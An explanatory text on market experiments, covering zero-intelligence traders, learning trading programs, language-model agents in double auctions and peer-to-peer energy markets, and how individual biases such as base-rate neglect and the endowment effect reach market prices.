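The finding weakens the claim that double auctions in general make intelligence unnecessary. Ladley (2012) explains in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* that many real exchanges keep an order in place until somebody accepts it or its owner withdraws it. But a person whose bid attracts no seller can withdraw it and make a better one without waiting for the exchange to cancel all orders. Gode and Sunder's programs could not decide to withdraw a bid, and the cancellation rule in effect did it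 for them.

### Whose rule is the no-loss rule?

Gode and Sunder treated the no-loss rule as "market discipline", a limit that the market imposes on its traders, much as a budget limits Becker's shoppers. Gjerstad and Shachat argue that this is a mistake. Suppose Luis has $50 and values a jar of honey at $7. The organisers have good reason to stop him from bidding more than $50, since he could not pay. But they have no reason to hold him to $7, and they could not do so anyway because they don't know what the honey is worth to him, so that limit has to come from Luis himself.

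On this view the no-loss rule describes the trader. Gjerstad and Shachat identify it with individual rationality, game theorists' term for refusing any trade that would leave one worse off. They conclude that Gode and Sunder had shown the opposite of what they claimed. Under the same trading rules, the market was efficient when traders followed the no-loss rule and inefficient when they did not.

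They also point to a 1975 theorem by Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter, which shows that people who propose trades at random, but accept only those that do not make them worse off, will eventually reach a Pareto-efficient allocation under fairly weak conditions. As long as the allocation is inefficient, some exchange would help somebody and harm nobody, and people who keep making proposals will eventually find it. The first welfare theorem, by comparison, assumes that everyone chooses the best bundle they can afford. But the 1975 proof lets people trade the same goods repeatedly. Gode and Sunder did not allow resale, so a badly matched trade in their market was permanent.

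Trading rules therefore still matter. In the honey market, suppose each buyer is paired with a seller at random. If every pair trades, the surplus is always $6. If pairs who would lose by trading walk away, the average over the six possible pairings rises to $8. To get the last $2 reliably, the market needs a way to bring together the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs. A double auction tends to do that by giving priority to high bids and low asks. In a larger example from *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009), five buyers and five sellers who obey the no-loss rule could capture as little as a third of the possible surplus.

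Tubaro agrees with Gjerstad and Shachat that the rule is part of the trader's behavior, but she does not think it makes the programs rational in the economist's usual sense. She places them somewhere between full rationality and none, because they improve their position without selecting for the best deal. A buyer program with a value of 100 is as likely to bid 99 as 1.

She also finds a trace of rationality in the rule that each program must trade its most profitable unit first. The nineteenth-century engineer Jules Dupuit described a household that buys water first for personal needs, then for scrubbing the house, then for the garden and finally for a fountain. If water became more expensive, the household would give up the fountain first. It would be very odd to stop drinking and keep the fountain running. The programs could not make that kind of mistake because Gode and Sunder had fixed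 the order of the units in advance.

Sunder defended the work in a chapter published thirty years after the original paper. He maintains that avoiding losses demands so little of traders that it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary budget limit. But he also says that traders need the judgment to avoid losses, and that the freedom to refuse an offer does not help someone who doesn't know when to use it. He now concludes that a "weak pursuit of self-interest may be sufficient" for an efficient allocation. That is more modest than the claim in the 1993 paper that "learning, intelligence, or profit motivation is not necessary", and the evidence supports it better.

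The no-loss rule is the part of the experiment that matters most to whether markets need rational people or only self-interested ones, because it is a minimal form of self-interest. A trader who follows it refuses to be made worse off but does not seek the largest gain. Adding the rule to the random programs raised efficiency by about 20 percentage points. Replacing those programs with business students, who could plan, remember and learn, did not raise efficiency further.

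However, even this much self-interest requires some knowledge. The programs always knew exactly what each unit was worth to them, which Duffy considers perhaps a stronger assumption than the no-loss rule. The buyers of the useless tonic in the earlier example also refused to pay more than they thought it was worth, but they still lost money. People do not always obey the rule even when they know their values. Duffy notes that in some auction experiments, people bid more than the value the experimenter had assigned them.

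### Do the prices settle down?

Gode and Sunder also claimed that the no-loss rule makes prices converge to equilibrium. In their simulations, prices do become less erratic towards the end of each period. Buyers with high values and sellers with low costs tend to trade early, as Ana and Dov did, and those who remain can agree only on prices near equilibrium. When everyone returns for the next period, prices scatter again.

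Gjerstad and Shachat dispute that this is convergence. The median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 in simulations of the random traders and 1.70 in markets of people. The figure for people comes from the sixth period onwards, after they had had some practice, but practice would not have helped the programs, which have no memory. Gjerstad and Shachat ask readers to imagine a grain exchange where the price of a wheat contract jumps from $624 to $371 to $736 in one morning and does much the same every day. Nobody would say that prices in such a market had converged, even if the last trade of the day was near equilibrium.

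An experiment by Paul Brewer and colleagues, which Duffy describes, supports this criticism. They replaced every unit as soon as somebody traded it, so that the traders with the most to gain never disappeared from the market. Under these conditions, prices still tended to settle when people traded, but not when the random programs did.

A market can realise nearly all the surplus even when its prices are erratic, because the price of a trade only determines how the two sides divide the gain. But erratic prices make each trader's profit depend on luck and are a poor guide for anyone outside the market who is deciding, say, whether to plant wheat. Gode and Sunder's results therefore give much stronger support to the claim that markets realise the gains from trade than to the claim that market prices are orderly.

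Markets of random traders can nevertheless reproduce some price effects that equilibrium theory gets wrong. Suppose a government bans honey prices above $8. The ban should change nothing in theory, since the equilibrium price is between $5 and $7. Yet in laboratory markets with people, ceilings of this kind have lowered prices. They also lower prices in markets of random programs, because a ceiling rules out the highest asks and so lowers the average. Ladley reports that a later study by Gode and Sunder reproduced five of the seven effects that earlier experimenters had found when they imposed price limits on people. But a limit imposed after people have found the equilibrium has no effect on prices. People therefore seem to trade more like the random programs when a market is new to them.

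### Ecological rationality

Vernon Smith later developed a broader view of why markets work, based on what he called "ecological rationality". This is a property of rules and customs that have developed through trial and error. In his 2002 Nobel lecture, he distinguished it from the deliberate reasoning people use to work out the best action or design an institution. By following such rules and customs, people can achieve results that none of them planned or could have calculated. The students in his first experiments did not know each other's values and costs, so none of them could have worked out the equilibrium price, but their prices came within a few cents of it.

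Sunder makes a similar argument with an analogy from biology. Many of the bright colours in birds' feathers come from the arrangement of tiny fibres, and a crushed feather turns dull brown or grey. He thinks a market can likewise have properties that one would not find by studying its traders one at a time. He suggests that societies may have kept double auctions because the auctions served their users well. The laboratory results are consistent with that history but are not evidence for it, since they show only how the rules perform.

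The word "ecological" also implies that rules suit some surroundings better than others. Antoni Bosch-Domènech and Sunder linked as many as ten double auctions in a chain, with middlemen who bid at random, buying in one market and selling in the next. Duffy reports that the chain was almost fully efficient when the middlemen had to pass goods on immediately. When they could hold inventory or sell goods they did not yet have, the longer chains became less efficient.

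The double auction has also performed badly with people, in experiments that Vernon Smith and colleagues published in 1988. Participants traded an asset that made a payment after every period, and they could resell it at any time. Its fundamental value, the expected total of its remaining payments, fell steadily as fewer payments remained. In inexperienced groups, the price typically started below this value, rose far above it in the middle periods and crashed near the end.

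## Learning and bargaining: what more intelligent traders change

Gode and Sunder's random programs realised nearly all the surplus, but their prices scattered as widely in the last period as in the first. When people trade, prices usually settle. People remember what has happened and change their offers, and programs that several researchers have written to do little else show how much learning a market needs. More capable traders can also bargain harder, and recent experiments with language models suggest this sometimes makes a market worse.

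### A trader that adjusts its margin

Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, gave random traders a simple form of learning and called the result "zero-intelligence plus", or ZIP. As Cliff (2006) explains in *ZIP60*, each seller adds a profit margin to its cost to get the price it would ask. If a jar of honey costs Eli $5 and his margin is 20%, he would ask $6. Each buyer similarly subtracts a margin from what the good is worth to it.

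Whenever any trader makes an offer, each program compares it with the price it would have quoted. Sellers then follow these rules, and buyers follow the same rules in reverse.

| What has just happened | What the seller does |
|---|---|
| Someone traded at or above the seller's own price | Raises its margin |
| A rival accepted a bid at or below the seller's own price | Lowers its margin, if it still has something to sell |
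| An ask at or below the seller's own price found no buyer | Lowers its margin, if it still has something to sell |

A program moves its price only part of the way towards the latest price. Suppose Eli would ask $6 and a jar sells for $6.60. With a learning rate of 30%, his new price is $6 + 0.3 × $0.60 = $6.18, and his margin rises to 23.6%. The full version sets its target a small random amount past the latest price and smooths its adjustments so that one odd trade has little effect.

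A ZIP trader makes no forecasts and keeps no list of past prices. Yet Cliff and Bruten found that groups of ZIP traders behaved much more like groups of people than groups of random traders did. They proposed that traders need slightly more intelligence than previously thought, about as much as ZIP has, for a double auction to reach equilibrium.

### A trader that estimates its chances

Gjerstad and Dickhaut (1995), in *Price Formation in Double Auctions*, proposed a trader that weighs the profit from an offer against the chance that somebody will accept it. A seller estimates that chance from recent offers, assuming that a buyer who paid a certain price would also have paid less, and that an ask nobody took would also have been rejected at a higher price. The estimated chance of selling at a given price is therefore A/(A + R), where A is the number of trades at that price or more and R is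 the number of rejected asks at that price or less.

Suppose the last five jars sold for $5.50, $5.80, $6.00, $6.20 and $6.60, and nobody accepted offers to sell at $6.10, $6.50 or $7.00. For each price, Eli multiplies his estimated chance of a trade by the profit he would make.

| Ask | A | R | Estimated chance | Profit if sold | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.80 | 4 | 0 | 100% | $0.80 | $0.80 |
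| $6.00 | 3 | 0 | 100% | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| $6.20 | 2 | 1 | 67% | $1.20 | $0.80 |
| $6.60 | 1 | 2 | 33% | $1.60 | $0.53 |

His best ask is $6.00. The program then picks a random price close to it. Gjerstad and Dickhaut found that without this randomness, the traders explored too few prices and the market became unstable.

The trader maximises its expected profit, but its beliefs are crude. In the main simulations it bases them only on the offers leading up to the last five trades. It has no information about other traders' values or costs, and ignores how its own offers might change their behaviour. In a 1986 model by Robert Wilson, by contrast, traders know each other's equilibrium strategies and revise their beliefs by the laws of probability. Gjerstad and Dickhaut thought Wilson's model overstated the rationality required, because people arrive at an experiment knowing very little about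 one another.

### Why a little learning steadies prices

Gjerstad and Dickhaut compared 100 simulations of their traders with 100 simulations of random traders and with seven laboratory markets with human traders. Each market ran for nine periods and had four buyers and four sellers, each of whom could trade up to three units per period. The equilibrium price was $2.35.

| | People | Learning programs | Random programs |
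|---|---|---|---|
| Average price error, first two periods | 10.1 cents | 13.8 cents | 27.6 cents |
| Average price error, last two periods | 2.2 cents | 3.1 cents | 20.9 cents |
| Efficiency, first two periods | 90.7% | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Efficiency, last two periods | 97.0% | 99.9% | 96.7% |

By the end, the learning programs' price errors were 85% smaller than the random programs', but their efficiency was only about three percentage points higher. Learning therefore does much more to make prices orderly than to increase the gains from trade, at least in a market this simple. People started out less efficient than the random programs and ended up about as efficient.

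Prices settle because traders with very different costs come to make nearly the same offer. A random seller whose jar costs $2 may ask any price from $2 up. Under Gjerstad and Dickhaut's rule, Dov, whose jar also costs $2, would use the same recent prices as Eli and also ask $6.00. After five periods of one simulation, sellers were certain they could sell at $2.32 and thought they had no chance above $2.38. Every seller with a cost of $2.30 or less had the same best ask, $2.34. Small errors remained because several sellers in a row might undercut one another by a cent before a buyer accepted.

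This explains why prices bunch together, but not why they do so near equilibrium. Suppose honey starts at $7.50 a jar. Dov and Eli both want to sell, but only Ana will buy, so one of them is left with a jar and lowers his price. At $4.50, Ana and Luis both want to buy and only Dov will sell, so the disappointed buyer bids more. Between $5 and $7, only Carla and Fay are left without a trade. Carla will not bid more than $4 and Fay will not ask less than $8, so neither moves the price. The shopkeeper who raises her price when she sells out follows much the same rule, but here every trader applies it.

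The programs also adapt to change. In another simulation, all values and costs rose by 50 cents after the fifth period. By then, traders' beliefs were concentrated around the old price, but by the end of the seventh period they were trading near the new equilibrium of $2.85. Rejected bids were enough to shift their estimates, so the programs needed no direct information about the change.

ZIP traders and Gjerstad–Dickhaut traders follow quite different rules, but with either kind, prices settle roughly as they do with human traders. The pattern in the market is therefore weak evidence of how people reason, as it was with Becker's shoppers.

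### People against programs

If simple learning is enough to steady a market, it might also be enough to trade profitably against people. Das, Hanson and colleagues at IBM tested this in *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction* (2001). They ran the first experiments in which people and programs traded with each other in a double auction. The programs used extended versions of the two learning rules above.

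The programs consistently earned more than the people. This surprised the team, because markets of only people or only programs had come close to perfect efficiency. Prices also stayed far from equilibrium, although they had settled reliably in both kinds of unmixed market.

Cliff compares what traders earned with what they would have earned if every trade had taken place at the equilibrium price. ZIP traders earned 103% of that amount, modified Gjerstad–Dickhaut traders 102%, and people 88%. A trader can exceed 100% by buying below the equilibrium price or selling above it. If people and programs had the same amount to gain, the programs' extra 2% or 3% accounts for only a small part of the 12% that people lost. No trader received the rest, and the market as a whole realised about 95% of the surplus. These averages come from only six experiments, two of them with ZIP traders.

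The programs may have won because they can watch every offer and react without getting tired or distracted, not because they reason better. *Why Robots Failed* reports that people sometimes beat programs that handled one order at a time but never beat programs that handled several at once, a difference that has more to do with attention than with judgment.

There is also no single best rule for a rational trader to follow. Cliff notes that the modified Gjerstad–Dickhaut trader beat ZIP when only programs took part, but did no better than ZIP against people. Even speed can be a handicap. A ZIP seller lowers its price when no buyer accepts a rival's lower ask. If all the sellers are fast ZIP programs and all the buyers are people, the sellers can undercut one another several times before any buyer has typed a bid.

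### Language models in Smith's first market

Unlike ZIP traders, large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can read the whole history of a market and reason about it in words. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) reran Vernon Smith's first market with language models in place of people to test how well the models trade. The 11 buyers and 11 sellers had the same values and costs as Smith's students, so theory again predicted six trades at $2.00.

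Struski and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 22 agents in a market used the same model. They ran ten separate markets of five rounds with each model, and the published figures are averages over the ten.

A round had at most 300 turns. On each turn, the software picked an agent at random from those that had not yet traded. It showed the agent its own value or cost, the best bid and ask, and all earlier offers. The agent could then make an offer under the usual double-auction rules. The instructions told agents to maximise profit and not to trade at a loss. They also mentioned that a cap on orders could end the round, but they didn't state the cap or advise agents how to weigh a better price against the risk of not trading.

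The table shows the first and last rounds. Price dispersion is the same measure of deviation from $2.00 that Smith used.

| Traders | Trades | Efficiency | Price dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5, then 6.2 | 79%, then 91% | 27.6%, then 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4, then 4.1 | 83%, then 72% | 24.7%, then 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6, then 3.5 | 47%, then 67% | 20.1%, then 15.6% |
| People (Smith) | 5, then 6 | – | 11.8%, then 3.5% |

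Only GPT-5.4 mini's prices moved toward equilibrium over the rounds, as human traders' prices do, and in the fifth round they were still about as dispersed as human prices in the first. GPT-5.4 did worst, with efficiency that varied between 36% and 67% from round to round and did not steadily improve.

The main reason was that GPT-5.4 agents improved the best offer one cent at a time and rarely accepted an offer until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed. If the best bid and the best ask start $1 apart and each turn narrows the gap by a cent, a trade takes 100 turns, so a round has time for about three trades. GPT-5.4 agents averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades per round.

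Missed trades account for only part of the loss. The best three trades in this market would realise 80% of the total surplus. In the third round, GPT-5.4 agents averaged three trades but realised only 56%, so the agents that traded were often not those with the most to gain.

The other models bargained differently. Gemini agents typically accepted an offer when the gap was still about 50 cents. Among GPT-5.4 mini agents, buyers accepted at a gap of around 25 cents, while sellers mostly waited for it to close. Over 90% of the sellers' improvements were one-cent cuts, but nearly 40% of the buyers' were larger than 25 cents. This may be why GPT-5.4 mini's average price stayed above $2.00 throughout, though it fell from $2.33 to $2.13. A readiness to settle is not enough to make a market efficient. Gemini agents were the quickest to accept an offer, yet their efficiency fell as low as 58%.

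Struski and colleagues also looked at Gemini's written reasoning, the only reasoning they could see. When an agent accepted an offer, it used words such as "secure" and "waiting" more often and words such as "strategic" and "maximize" less often. They treat this as only suggestive, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its decision.

They acknowledge that GPT-5.4 might have made more trades in longer rounds, but they argue that speed matters in itself, since a market wastes surplus for as long as it is out of equilibrium. That is a fair reply, although the 300-turn limit is arbitrary, and agents that do not know the deadline can hardly judge the risk of waiting. The agents could have learned something about the deadline from earlier rounds, because the record numbered every turn.

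The researchers are also cautious about the smaller model's success. They did not design the experiment to test whether size matters, and comparing two OpenAI models cannot show that it does. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may trade differently.

In 2024, Jia and Yuan reran Smith's experiments with older language models and reported that prices did not converge. According to Struski and colleagues, Jia and Yuan's market recorded the agents' prices and matched any bid and ask that crossed, without requiring each new offer to beat the last. Since both the models and the rules differed, we cannot tell which explains the partial convergence in 2026.

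### A better price or a surer trade

*Toward an Agent-Based Computational Modeling of Bargaining Strategies* points out that traders care about their own profits and have no reason to bid at random just because it would benefit the group. They may even act "too smart for their own interests".

Skilful bargaining can shrink the total gains from trade. For example, a seller has one jar that cost her nothing, and she can name one price to one buyer. She knows only that his value for it is equally likely to be anything from zero to $10. If she asks for *a* dollars, he buys with probability 1 − *a*/10, so her expected profit is *a*(1 − *a*/10), which is highest when she asks for $5.

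| Ask | Chance of a sale | Seller's expected profit | Buyer's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 80% | $1.60 | $3.20 | $4.80 |
| $5 | 50% | $2.50 | $1.25 | $3.75 |

The two could gain at most $5.00 on average, which they would get if the seller gave the jar away. If a modest seller asks for $2, they get 96% of that. A perfectly rational and self-interested seller asks for $5, which leaves her 90 cents better off on average than at $2 and the buyer $1.95 worse off. Their combined gain falls because buyers who value the jar at between $2 and $5 now go without it.

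Competition normally limits this loss, because a seller who holds out for too much may lose the sale to a rival. Gjerstad and Dickhaut's traders also maximise expected profit, and their markets realised 99.9% of the surplus. But competition limits the loss only if rivals have time to undercut each other. The 11 sellers in GPT-5.4's markets did so too slowly, and the round often ended before competition could take effect.

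Improving an offer by a single cent can still be a good strategy for one trader. Cliff (2022), in *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders*, describes a program called Shaver that only does this, yet in some circumstances has beaten ZIP and other learning programs. Shaver can get a good price when others are in a hurry to trade. If everyone trades like Shaver, nobody is in a hurry, and no trade happens until the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers closes.

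The GPT-5.4 agents bargained poorly. They aimed to maximise profit, but together they earned only about half of what was available. They also made needless concessions. In almost every run, the side that made the second opening offer started at the worst price it could accept, which would have left it no profit if the other side had agreed. Traders who concede everything at the start and then haggle over a cent are not very rational, so the experiment shows the damage that badly judged ambition can do. The calculation with one seller is better evidence that well-judged ambition can also do damage.

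The trading rules do much to determine whether hard bargaining wastes surplus or only redistributes it. Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026), in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, simulated ten households with spare solar power and ten that wanted to buy it. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini made each household's offers. The utility bought power at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and sold it at 20 cents, so each kilowatt-hour traded between households produced a surplus of 10 cents.

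In each of 100 rounds, every agent submitted a single bid or ask and all trades took place at one price, so the agents could not keep haggling until time ran out. They traded large volumes from the first round, while simple learning programs needed about 40 rounds to catch up. But the price rose gradually from about 14 cents to 18 and was still rising at the end. Lotfi and colleagues think the sellers' agents kept asking for more because they inferred that buyers would accept almost any price below 20 cents. Trading volume stayed high, so hardly any surplus was lost, but the sellers' share of the 10 cents rose from 4 to 8 and the buyers' fell from 6 to 2.

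## Averaging, self-selection and arbitrage: how errors reach prices

In nearly all the markets described so far, an experimenter or a programmer told traders what a unit was worth to them. People who buy shares, houses or insurance have to judge this for themselves, and they often judge badly. Some economists expect prices to be accurate anyway, because individual errors cancel out, people who doubt their own judgment stay out of the market, experience teaches the others, and rational traders profit by betting against any remaining errors.

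### Which errors cancel

Suppose a share is worth $100, and 100 people estimate its value independently. They are right on average, but their estimates have a standard deviation of $20. The average of all 100 estimates is much more accurate, because the overestimates and underestimates largely offset each other. Its standard deviation is $20 divided by the square root of 100, or $2. With 10,000 people it would be 20 cents.

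Now suppose everyone also tends to guess $10 too high. The average of the 100 estimates is then about $110, give or take $2, and asking more people only brings it closer to $110. *Do Markets Correct Biases in Probability Judgment?* (Camerer, 1990) defines a bias as a systematic error that remains when many people's judgments are combined.

Errors that are not consistently too high or too low can also survive averaging if people share them. Suppose a quarter of the variance in people's errors comes from a newspaper article they have all read. The shared part of the error then has a standard deviation of $10, and averaging does not reduce it. Even the average of a million estimates would typically miss by about $10.

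Unlike an average, a market price depends on marginal buyers and sellers, as Fehr and Tyran (2005) point out in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*. These are the people who would change their minds about trading if the price moved a little. In the honey market, Ana would pay up to $10 for a jar and the equilibrium price is between $5 and $7. If she wrongly thought the jar was worth $15 to her, she would still buy it and the equilibrium price would not change.

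Errors can also reduce surplus without changing the price. Suppose Carla overestimates the value of a jar to her by $5 and would pay $9, while Luis underestimates its value to him by $5 and would pay only $2. Their errors cancel, and the market can still clear at $6. But Carla now gets the jar instead of Luis, whose true value for it is $3 higher, so the surplus falls from $10 to $7.

### People who doubt themselves

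People in a market can choose how much to trade, or whether to trade at all. If those who reason badly tend to hold back, prices will mostly reflect the views of those who reason well. Gary Becker said in an interview that the division of labour, and the resulting sorting of people, "strongly attenuates if not eliminates" the effects of limited rationality on the economy as a whole.

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, tested this idea on 15 well-known errors of reasoning. They recruited 2,153 people online. Each person tried to solve 15 problems that had a correct answer, and on average they got 28% of them right. In most versions of the experiment, the researchers then put them in groups of ten and used one of three arrangements to let them decide how much weight their own answer would carry:

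- In a betting market, each person had 100 points and could bet any number of them on being right. People who were right shared all the points bet, in proportion to their bets.
- In an auction, the five highest bidders paid what they had bid, and won 100 points if their own answer was right.
- In a committee, each person could cast up to 100 votes for their own answer. Everyone in the group earned more if a larger share of the votes went to the right answer.

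In the betting market, the price of a bet on the right answer is that answer's share of all the points bet. Suppose three people out of ten are right. If everyone bets the same amount, the price equals the share of people who are right, 30%. If those three bet 80 points each and the others bet 40, the price is 240/520, or 46%. If the three bet 40 each and the others bet 80, the price is 120/680, or 18%.

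Across all the problems, people with the right answer bet 65 points on average and people with a wrong answer bet 47. The bids and votes showed similar gaps, so all three arrangements reduced errors on average. But some errors shrank a great deal, others hardly changed, and some grew. The examples in the table illustrate the errors but are not the problems used in the study.

| Error | Example | Effect of self-selection |
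|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth bias | Guessing that $100 at 5% interest becomes $300 in 40 years, when it becomes $704 | Shrinks a lot |
| Shallow reasoning | Stopping after one or two steps of a problem that takes many | Shrinks a lot |
| Base-rate neglect | Judging a positive medical test without considering how rare the disease is | Hardly changes |
| Correlation neglect | Treating two news reports that rely on the same source as separate evidence | Hardly changes |
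| Winner's curse | Bidding for a firm without asking why its owner would accept | Grows |

In the classic example of the winner's curse, the owner of a firm knows what it is worth to her, but a potential buyer knows only that any value from zero to $100 is equally likely. The firm is worth 50% more to him because he could run it better. If he offers $60, she accepts only if the firm is worth less than that to her. When she accepts, the firm is therefore worth $30 to her on average and $45 to him, so he loses an average of $15. Whatever he offers, he can expect to lose a quarter of it if she accepts, so he should not bid at all.

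Enke and colleagues had predicted that the differences would depend on whether people know when they are wrong. To test this, they asked some participants how certain they were of each answer and calculated the correlation between confidence and accuracy for each problem. It was highest, at 0.39, for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that red is due after a run of black. It was lowest, at −0.13, for regression to the mean, where a typical error is to expect a firm that has just had its best year to do equally well the next year.

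These correlations predicted quite well which errors the three arrangements would reduce. Across the 15 problems, the two measures had a correlation of 0.76 when the researchers compared different groups of people, and 0.93 when the same people stated their confidence and then bet, bid or voted.

Self-selection depends on whether people who are wrong feel less sure than people who are right. General overconfidence matters much less. People were overconfident on average about all 15 problems, but this doesn't stop self-selection from working, because the same five people would win the auction if every bidder became more confident and bid 10 points more.

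It is harder to say why people can sense some errors but not others. Enke and colleagues suspect that a misleading intuition makes people feel sure of a wrong answer, whereas a complicated problem makes them feel unsure. For nine of the problems, they checked whether answers clustered on a single value. Around half of all answers to the correlation problem were the same, and confidence was unrelated to being right. Answers to the compound-interest problem were more scattered, and confidence was a better guide to who was right. One exception to this pattern was a set of trick questions, where many people gave the same tempting wrong answer but self-selection still reduced the error quite well. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

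Economists seem to expect too much of self-selection. Enke and colleagues asked 38 researchers, most of them specialists in behavioural or experimental economics, to predict how much the auction would reduce seven of the errors. The researchers generally overestimated the reduction and expected it to vary less between errors than it did.

The betting and auction results show self-interest making up for some irrationality. People who suspect they are wrong hold back to avoid losing money, but this works only for errors they suspect. Holding back can also make a price more accurate without making people better off. For example, someone who needs insurance but finds the policies confusing may not buy any, which may make the price more accurate but leave her unprotected.

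Prices may also become less accurate if too many traders stop responding to them. In *Asset Pricing and Asymmetric Reasoning*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2012) found that some traders in experimental asset markets did stop, and that assets were priced more accurately when a larger share of traders still responded. They suggest that the traders who stopped could not reconcile the prices with their own reasoning.

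### What experience teaches

The experiments by Enke and colleagues gave people no chance to learn from a bad bet. Real traders may improve with practice. Economists have studied this most closely for the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more because they own it.

A standard test gives half the participants a mug and the other half a chocolate bar, at random, and then offers each person a swap. Suppose 60% of people prefer the mug. Then 60% of the chocolate group and 40% of the mug group should swap. Because the groups are equal in size, half of all participants should swap, whatever share prefers the mug. But when Jack Knetsch ran this test in 1989, about 90% of each group kept what they had.

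This reluctance reduces the gains from trade. Suppose the honey sellers already own their jars and value them at $2, $5 and $8, but each demands 50% more than that to sell. Eli now wants at least $7.50 and Luis will pay only $7, so they don't trade. Only Ana and Dov do, and the total gain is $8 instead of a possible $10.

John List reported in 2003 that the most experienced dealers in sports memorabilia did not show the endowment effect. But trading experience may not have been the cause, because people who part with their possessions easily may be more likely to become dealers. List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, therefore assigned experience at random.

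At a sports-card show near Chicago, List recruited 60 people who did not normally trade. He gave each one an item of memorabilia and offered to swap it for another. Half then received a package of cards and memorabilia worth about $25, plus a ticket in a $500 lottery for every trade they made with the dealers at the show. List repeated the swap test with different goods in December and February. The table shows how many people swapped.

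| | September | December | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged to trade | 10% | 34% | 55% |
| Not encouraged to trade | 13% | 11% | 21% |

By February, the people who had gained experience were swapping about as often as they would if ownership made no difference. Random assignment makes this better evidence than the comparison with dealers, but List acknowledges that his samples were small. He also mentions that people he had rewarded for trading may have felt he wanted them to trade again. That could produce the same figures without any change in how they valued their possessions.

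List cites nine laboratory and field studies that broadly agree with his earlier findings. In separate work from 2004, he found that experience mostly affects sellers. Experienced people demanded about $17 less than inexperienced people to give up an item, but offered only $2 to $4 more to acquire one.

What people learn is less clear. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, distinguish uncertainty about which good to choose from uncertainty about trading itself, and suspect the second matters more. If they are right, List's participants may simply have become comfortable with swapping. That would help them realise gains from trade, but not make them better at judging what a share is worth.

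Professional traders have biases too, including myopic loss aversion, which combines loss aversion with a habit of judging investments over short periods. Suppose a woman dislikes a loss twice as much as she likes an equal gain. She would refuse an even chance of winning $180 or losing $100, because the gain counts for 0.5 × 180 = 90 and the loss, doubled, counts for 0.5 × 200 = 100.

If she considers two such bets together, she has a one in four chance of winning $360, a one in two chance of winning $80, and a one in four chance of losing $200. The gains now count for 90 + 40 = 130 and the loss for 100, so she accepts. An investor who checks her shares every day is like someone who judges each bet separately, and may avoid shares that would suit her over ten years.

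Haigh and List (2005), in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, compared students with traders from the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures and options exchange. The traders were more prone to myopic loss aversion than the students, although Haigh and List wrote in an early draft (2002) that they had expected the traders to be much less prone to it. Other researchers later argued that the bias appears only in highly artificial experiments, but it has since reappeared in tests with longer investment periods and more realistic returns.

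Professionals' loss aversion also affects actual trades. *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?* (Bathala, 2005) summarises a study of traders at the same exchange. Traders who had lost money went on to buy contracts for more than the previous price and sell them for less, so they traded on worse terms.

Experience therefore seems to help with some errors more than others. A few months of swapping memorabilia may have removed the endowment effect, but long practice as a trader did not remove loss aversion. Fehr and Tyran add that people who misjudge probabilities often keep doing so after trading repeatedly.

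### Turning a taxicab into a share

The best evidence on such misjudgments comes from markets based on a problem by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In a city, 85% of taxicabs are green and 15% are blue. A cab hits a pedestrian at night, and a witness says it was blue. Tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was blue?

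The correct answer is about 41%, but most people say 80%. If the witness sees 100 cabs, 85 green and 15 blue, the witness will correctly call 12 of the blue cabs blue and mistake 17 of the green cabs for blue ones. So only 12 of the 29 cabs that the witness calls blue are blue. People who answer 80% neglect the base rate, which is the share of all cabs that are blue.

*Do Biases in Probability Judgment Matter in Markets?* (Camerer, 1987) was a pioneering experiment that put this kind of problem into a market. Ganguly, Kagel and Moser (2000), in *Do Asset Market Prices Reflect Traders' Judgment Biases?*, later created an asset whose value depended on the cab calculation. As Fehr and Tyran describe it, the asset was a share in a company that paid 500 francs, an experimental currency, if the company succeeded and 50 if it failed. Traders knew the initial probability of success, which was either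 15% or 85%, and heard the forecast of an analyst who was right 80% of the time. The share became worthless after a single payment, so that payment was the only reason to buy it.

If success has a prior probability of 15% and the analyst predicts success, the problem is identical to the one about the blue cab. The share is worth 500 × 0.41 + 50 × 0.59 = 234.5 francs on average. A trader who neglects the base rate thinks it is worth 500 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 = 410 francs. The table gives both values for all four cases.

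| Prior chance of success | Analyst predicts | Correct value | Biased value | Who values it more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Success | 234.5 | 410 | Biased traders |
| 15% | Failure | 68 | 140 | Biased traders |
| 85% | Success | 482 | 410 | Rational traders |
| 85% | Failure | 315.5 | 140 | Rational traders |

Each trader started with two shares and enough money to buy every share in the market. Before trading, they wrote down how likely they thought success was. They traded in a double auction over 16 periods. In most periods, the median estimate was at or very near the biased answer. Seeing market prices and their own profits did not teach most of them to use the base rate.

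Prices were nevertheless sometimes close to the correct value. When the prior chance was 85% and the analyst predicted failure, the average price was much nearer to the correct value than to the biased one. When the analyst predicted success instead, prices settled between the two values, which are fairly close together in that case. When the prior chance was 15%, prices were much nearer to the biased value.

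A hypothetical market shows why the two groups of traders might take turns setting the price. Suppose ten people own two shares each, and only two of them are rational. If the correct value of a share is 315.5 and the other eight think it is 140, the two rational traders want to buy all the shares and can afford to. They bid against each other, and the price rises towards 315.5. A single rational trader could buy all the shares for a little over 140 each, so accurate prices require competition among rational traders.

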